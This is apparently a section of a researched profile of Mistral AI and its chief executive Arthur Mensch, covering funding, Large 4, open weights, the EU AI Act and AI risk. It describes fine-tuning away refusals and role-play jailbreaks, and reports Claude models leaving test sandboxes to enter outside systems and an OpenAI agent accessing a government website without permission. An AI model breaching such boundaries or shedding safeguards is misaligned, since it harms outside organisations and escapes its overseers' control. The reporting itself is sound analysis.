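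Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the experts had specialized in subjects such as biology or philosophy, and found almost no sign of it. The router's choices seemed to depend more on syntax. For example, it sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts every time.

### Mistral Large and the Microsoft agreement

Mistral had introduced a closed commercial model, Mistral Medium, in the same month as Mixtral. It departed more conspicuously from open release on 26 February 2024 with Mistral Large, its strongest model, available through its own service and Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft also invested $16 million. On the same day as the Mistral Large release, Mistral opened a chatbot, Le Chat, which it renamed Vibe in 2026.

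Mensch told Gil that Mistral kept its best models closed for a commercial reason: open models made the company known, but revenue from premium models had to fund them. He added that some customers received the commercial models' weights and could modify them, so the closed and open models had more in common than the terms suggest. The founders had told investors in 2023 that they would keep the best models closed, so the decision was a change only for people who knew Mistral by its free releases.

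Mensch's reason for working with Microsoft was that large companies dislike taking on new suppliers. Each new supplier has to pass purchasing and risk checks, but one that sells through a cloud platform the company already uses can skip much of that process. He said about 1,000 customers came through Azure almost immediately. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that in April 2024 Mensch was saying that it was unsafe to let American competitors set the ground rules for AI and that Europe needed its own champion. The agreement sat awkwardly with these arguments because Mistral now relied on an American competitor to reach many of its customers.

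Mistral later made its top models more open again. In July 2024 it let researchers download Mistral Large 2 but charged for commercial use. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, under the same permissive licence as Mistral 7B.

### Investors

Mensch raised far more money than the founders had planned for.

| Date | Raised | Valuation |
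|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | about €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | over €2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion |

By mid-2024 Mistral had raised more than five times the 200 million that the memo gave as the cost of overtaking GPT-4. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) judged that the company still needed "far more commercial traction and capital to compete".

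The next two funding rounds brought in manufacturers. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in the 2025 round for 11% of the company. Samsung Electronics led the round of 8 September 2026, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest share sale ever completed by a European technology company. At the 2026 round's valuation, €3 billion buys about a seventh of Mistral.

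One of the co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with about €5 billion so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, thought it significant that the backing came from industrial companies rather than American venture capital. However, the American investors Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and the chipmaker Nvidia all invested again in 2026. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined for the first time.

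In January 2026, Mensch told students at École Polytechnique that AI was in an "industrial bubble", in which returns would come later than investors hoped. He warned that a panic could cut off private capital and said Mistral had to prepare for that. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March and raised €3 billion six months later.

### Customers, data centres and revenue

The founders wrote in 2023 that concentrating on Europe would in itself protect them from competitors. Within about a year, Mensch had rejected that idea. He told Gil that technology crosses borders too easily, so Mistral would sell everywhere, and its advantage would be models good at languages other than English.

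Mistral sold first to banks and other financial companies, which were the most ready to use AI. Mensch said that large companies mostly wanted help with programming, assistants that could search their own documents, and automated customer service. One customer, a temporary staffing agency, had cut the staff who contacted workers from 150 to seven. Many companies could not build such systems alone, and Mistral began to offer more finished products. Mensch told McKinsey that this suited Europe, where many companies still avoided public cloud services, often for good reasons, and wanted software they could run on their own premises.

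By January 2026 he had reversed another premise of the pitch. The founders had told investors that the value lay in the models themselves. In an interview with Axios, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026), he argued that it lay in adapting models to a customer's needs and in the customer's control over them. The new view fits a market in which many companies give away good models, and it suits Mistral, whose own models are not the best.

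In September 2026 Mistral counted more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and its own shareholder ASML, and operated in 20 countries. It also courted governments by offering AI sovereignty, the ability to run AI that no foreign government or supplier can switch off. In May 2026 Mensch urged the French National Assembly not to let foreign models become embedded in the armed forces, a policy that would clearly have benefited Mistral.

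That offer is more convincing from a company with its own computers. In 2023 the founders had planned to rent 1,536 Nvidia chips from cloud providers. The loan of March 2026 was for data centres near Paris and in Sweden, and Dominguez (2026) wrote in *Mistral raised €105M at seed with 6 employees, 4 weeks in* that 13,800 Nvidia chips were planned for the Paris site. In July, Microsoft, whose cloud Mistral had needed two years earlier to find customers, signed an agreement worth several billion dollars to use part of Mistral's European capacity.

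Revenue is harder to pin down. Stellar Moments' summary has it growing twentyfold in the year to January 2026, which says little without the starting figure. Dominguez reported a target of over $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions and contracts) by the end of 2026. The September round valued Mistral at about $24 billion, so its investors paid some 24 times a level of sales that it had not yet been shown to reach. About 40% of revenue came from outside Europe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

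### The American cut-off of June 2026

Mensch's main sales argument became much easier to make in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for about two weeks. One model, Mythos, could find software flaws and carry out whole attacks on its own. European companies and governments had been trying to get access to it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

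"It's been a validation of what we've been warning our customers about," Mensch told Nolan. The episode did show that the risk was real. It is unclear how much business it brought Mistral, and the valuation Samsung accepted three months later may owe as much to Mistral's growth or general enthusiasm for AI as to the episode. Nolan also pointed out that Mistral had limits as a replacement because its models could not match the best American ones, or even some Chinese ones, and it still depended on American chips and, to some extent, American cloud services.

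### Mistral Large 4 and the claim to be catching up

Mistral responded with a much larger model that emphasised cybersecurity. It opened a preview of the model, Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) confirms. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active according to the announcement and 52 billion according to later listings. Either way, each token uses about a twentieth of the parameters, compared with more than a quarter in Mixtral. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

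Two days after the preview, Mensch said on the radio station France Inter that Mistral was "only a few months" from catching up with the American giants. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that he attributed a "technological leap" to using much more computing in training and promised a model far better at mathematics in the months ahead.

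The test results support a narrower claim. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Large 4 an average of 49.8% on three tests of programming by AI agents, ahead of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max. In a test that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, professional annotators rated programming work from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it:

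| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 4.22 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 |

Large 4 beat all three Chinese models, but it trailed Claude Opus 5 by more than it led the weakest of them. Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then, since Mistral mentioned Opus 5.5 in its announcement.

Mistral's Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task. This gives Mistral a real advantage with security teams that need the work done, but the score does not show that Large 4 is the more capable model. On the broader cybersecurity index that contains this test, Large 4 placed among the top five.

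Mistral's written announcement was more cautious than Mensch's remarks on the radio. It claimed that the model was competitive with the strongest open models and surpassed the best closed ones only in some areas, such as locating objects in images. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) says the company aims to have the strongest open-weight model outside China, and the results support this. Mensch's "few months" is plausible if he meant the time Mistral needs to reach the level the American laboratories had in October. Those laboratories will have improved by then, so Mistral could remain a few months behind for years. Technologist's *KI-Hoffnung Mistral sichert sich Rekordfinanzierung* (2026) still called the gap large after Mistral's record funding round, and pointed to the much greater financial resources of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

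Mistral has reduced but not ended its dependence on American technology. It can now train a leading open model and offer it to customers from European data centres, without an American cloud provider. The chips still come from Nvidia. If the US government restricted their export to Europe, customers could keep running Large 4 on the machines they have, but Mistral would struggle to train later models.

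### The French state and plans for a listing

On 17 November 2026 Mensch appeared at a conference in California held by the news organization Semafor. The moderator called Mistral "sort of a personal project" of President Emmanuel Macron and asked how it would fare if the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, then leading in the polls, won the April 2027 election. "We are not a personal project of Macron," Mensch replied, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). He said Macron had been very helpful, in the way American presidents promote American technology, and that he expected European support to continue whoever won.

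The French state holds an indirect stake in Mistral, and its investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in the September round. Cédric O, a member of the founding team, had been a minister under Macron. Mistral has therefore had connections in government from the start, but it is far from a state project, since most of its known funding came from private investors, many of them foreign.

A stock-market listing would give Mistral another source of capital. At Davos in January 2025, Mensch said that Mistral was "not for sale" and that a listing was "the plan". Two months later he told Fortune (2025) that he had meant only that a listing was the natural path for a company that wanted to stay independent, and that Mistral was not yet looking to list. In California he went further, saying that Europe was the "natural place" to list and that, although it would not happen in 2026, "we're definitely getting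 ready for it".

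## Mensch's public positions on open models, regulation and AI risk

Nearly everything Mensch argues for in public would also help Mistral, and critics often point this out in response. His commercial interest is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but some of them are sound regardless of it.

### The case for open weights

Mensch makes two arguments for publishing a model's weights. He says outsiders can examine an open model, which he regards as a guarantee of safety. He also says open models protect customers from their suppliers, a theme of the founders' 2023 memo that he developed in a LinkedIn post in July 2026. He wrote that sellers of closed models were forcing customers to let them retain data. As customers connect a model to their internal information, he argued, the seller sees that information, learns from it and gains "immense leverage" over their business. He added that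 these companies had a history of going after their most successful customers.

*Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes "Build or surrender", an essay Mensch published on 15 October. Mensch argued that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. He called leaving the most advanced models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is among those who think Europe has more to gain from using the most advanced models than from building them.

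The American cut-off of June 2026 showed that a supplier's government can take a model away. Mensch's claims about data are weaker. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, found some basis for the complaint about data retention, but noted that Mensch gave no evidence that suppliers use customers' information to choose whom to compete with. Mistral's own terms, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, allow it to train on data from free users and some paying subscribers unless they opt out.

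A company that runs an open model on its own machines avoids these problems, but it can do so with a Chinese model as easily as with one of Mistral's. Mistral has also kept some control over Large 4, its strongest model. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4*, companies may use and modify the model freely for their own purposes, but anyone selling access to it as a service needs a separate licence. Few companies own the eight high-end Nvidia chips that the standard version requires, so many will depend on a hosting company, and Mistral decides which hosts may offer the model.

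The argument about scrutiny is only partly right. With the weights, researchers can test a model privately, study its internal workings and repeat each other's experiments, but they cannot see what it was trained on. When Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025), of the European Open Source AI Index, accused the company of "open-washing" because it called the model open source while keeping the training data secret. Without that data, outsiders cannot check whether test questions appeared in the training text, or whether the company respected copyright.

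### Why released weights worry safety researchers

A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly correct the model, but a developer can do none of this for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals with a little further training, because developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several demonstrations. One team removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred examples, and a third found that further training weakened a model's refusals even when the data was harmless. Researchers have also removed a closed model's refusals through a service that let customers train it, but the model's owner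 could shut that service down.

The main defence of open release is that a model should be judged only by the danger it adds, which is small if criminals can already get an equally capable model elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) partly accepts this argument. It recommends light measures for open models well below the frontier and the most intensive testing for any that surpass the best closed ones. It also warns that comparing models on the day of release does not settle how much harm a model could do later. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act as models improved.

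### Safety testing of Mistral Large 4

When Mistral 7B came out in 2023, the researcher Paul Röttger told 404 Media that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned" in the company's public statements (*260 million AI company releases chatbot that gives detailed instructions on murder*). Mistral later wrote on its *Model weights* page that its open models "are not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to set up their own moderation. *Hannibal Mistral* (2026), which tested models up to May 2026, found that their default safety had improved somewhat but that simple role-play could still defeat it. Such testing is the kind of scrutiny Mensch has in mind, although finding a flaw does not fix the copies already in use.

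With Large 4, Mistral did more. Between the preview and the release of the weights in October 2026, it had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities attack the model to look for weaknesses. Mistral gave them a version with reduced moderation and expanded cybersecurity abilities. With the weights, Mistral published the share of malicious cybersecurity requests that Large 4 and other open models refused, averaged over three public test sets:

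| Model | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests, so it complied with about one in 30. This is a good result for a model that also performs legitimate security work without needless refusals. But the test applies to the model as Mistral released it, and an attacker can retrain it first. In 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposed a checklist for developers to report how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. The proposal fits this case well because a refusal rate doesn't measure that effort.

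Mistral acknowledged part of the problem. Antipov (2026) reports in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* that during the preview the company observed that Large 4 might help people carry out real attacks, although the model refused the attempts on live targets that the company saw. Mistral promised to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. As Cornelißen notes, people who run the weights themselves get such improvements only if they install a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do. Mistral is also preparing a special variant for vetted partners, who may test only their own systems or those whose owners have agreed, but this restriction does not apply to the weights already published.

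The comparison with other open models is more favourable to Mistral. On Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, the released Large 4 scored 51%, behind two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). On the test of reproducing and repairing software flaws, where the preview had scored 82%, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 79% for the released version, the same as MiMo. The release therefore gave attackers little they could not already get. But every developer can make this defence by pointing to the others' models, while the capabilities available to everyone keep growing. Mistral could also no longer use it if Mensch succeeded in catching up with the American laboratories.

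### The EU AI Act

Mensch wants the law to regulate applications of AI, such as a program that screens job candidates, rather than the underlying models. A general model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless, and the company that builds a product knows what the product is for. Critics usually reply that some dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, come with the model and therefore with every product built on it. The developer is in the best position to find and reduce these dangers, since a small company that buys access to the model often can't.

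The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mostly classified uses of AI by risk. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the makers of general-purpose models. In November, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022 and by then a member of Mistral's founding team, campaigned against the stricter rules. He helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's version would harm Europe's competitiveness. In September 2023 he and Mensch joined a committee that advised the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, on generative AI, as did Gaël Varoquaux, one of Mensch's thesis supervisors. As a minister in 2020, O had called for an EU authority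 to regulate large technology companies, and critics saw his new position as a conflict of interest. It is hard to say how much he influenced the French government, because it wanted a national AI champion anyway. Germany also had its own model builder, Aleph Alpha.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. It regulates models, which Mensch had opposed, but treats open ones more lightly. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the dangers throughout the model's life, according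 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, which describes the detailed guidance accompanying the law.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They doubted that the threshold would continue to identify the right companies.

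Mistral signed the code in July 2025, while Meta refused. That month Mensch joined other European chief executives in asking the EU to delay the Act's main duties by two years. A company can prepare to comply with a law while lobbying to postpone it, but the two decisions make it harder to describe him simply as an opponent or a supporter of the Act.

Mistral lists Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. Large 4 is harder to classify, but it may well be over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By the 6ND rule, a model with its roughly 50 billion active parameters would reach that total after about 33 trillion training tokens. The 3,800 Nvidia chips Mistral used could do that much work in about a month at 40% of their rated speed. Even if Large 4 is below the threshold, the restriction on hosting companies may disqualify its licence from the exemption for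 open models.

### AGI and existential risk

In April 2024 Mensch told The New York Times, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Mensch was comparing the way American technology executives talked about AGI with the creation of a god. AI World's *Arthur Mensch* also quotes the remark.

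He has since given more specific reasons for doubt. In January 2026, according to École Polytechnique, he told students that developers could build systems that solve certain problems well, such as writing code, but did not yet know how to build ones that understand humans or interact with the real world. He again played down apocalyptic risks on France Inter on 8 October 2026, according to Journal du Net. In the same interview he praised Large 4's ability to work on tasks for hours.

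The comparison with religion is about people's motives and does not rebut the argument for concern. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which Mensch was then leaving.

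The danger they describe could come from a machine that falls well short of godlike. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted, and nobody can yet reliably check what goals a model has acquired. A system will pursue almost any goal more successfully if it stays switched on and gains more resources. If it is also better than people at planning and at breaking into computers, people may be unable to stop it. Each of these steps can be doubted, but Mensch's disbelief in AGI answers only the last, and it does not answer even that one if "AGI" means something far beyond the abilities that would be dangerous.

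Events in 2026 gave the concern some support. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had three times reached the internet during tests and entered outside organizations' real systems (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). In September, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, got into an Australian government website without permission. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged laboratories to improve their models more slowly.

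Anthropic's later assessment, which covered a fourth case, makes it hard to say that the test incidents support only one side of the debate. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but human carelessness in the configuration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The incidents are a long way from human extinction, but they show that capable models can cross a boundary nobody meant them to cross, and better test procedures would only partly fix that.

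### The risks Mensch does stress

In June 2025 Mensch said the biggest risk of AI was that people would become lazy and lose their skills. He told students at Polytechnique in January 2026 that working without a computer was still very important for learning to reason. The worry is plausible and applies to both open and closed models, so it is one of the few that do not favour Mistral.

Mensch told the same students that people empathize with AI systems, and that these systems have ten times the power of social networks to influence them. If two companies owned the main ways of getting information, he said, they would have "excessive power to control thought", which he considered incompatible with democracy. He seems to have meant the factor of ten as emphasis rather than measurement. But if he is even roughly right, part of the danger lies in how a company trains its model, and rules that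 cover only applications would miss it. He also spoke of AI's use in weapons, but mainly as a reason for France to have its own AI.

Mensch has become more pessimistic about jobs. In 2025 he thought warnings of huge cuts in office work were overstated. In May 2026 he told a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital vulnerabilities that he did not rule out a rise in unemployment. Since at least early 2024 he had known of one stark example, the staffing agency that had cut nearly all of one team. His testimony to the French Senate in May 2024 had been about start-ups' need for more public research money, a more generous research tax credit and more flexible labour law.

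### "Negligence" and the refusal to slow down

On 29 September 2026 Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said that agents with many tools can "do things that you do not expect", and that companies therefore need systems to contain them. He also said Mistral gives its business customers ways to monitor their agents. CNBC reported that Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models.

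Others doubted the laboratories' motives too. Constantin quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, telling technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". The configuration error at Anthropic gives the charge of negligence some basis. The word "cover" is harder to justify, because Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself, and the day before Mensch's interview OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for not meeting the company's safety standards. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had easier ways to do it. The accusation is also awkward for Mensch because Mistral had published models it described as not tuned for safety.

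Mensch refuses to slow down because he believes that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model will close much of it. A company in third or fourth place that paused alone would give up its chance of catching up. The leading laboratories make a similar argument about each other and about China, which is why some of their staff want governments to impose a common limit.

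Mensch's emphasis has changed more than his position. He now admits that developers cannot fully predict what agents will do, and he takes job losses more seriously than he did in 2025. But he still wants to control how businesses use a model rather than limit how capable it becomes or who can have it, the same division he wanted in the AI Act. Monitoring can work for a bank that wants to control its own agents, but not against someone who downloads Large 4 to attack the bank, because the attacker will not install it.
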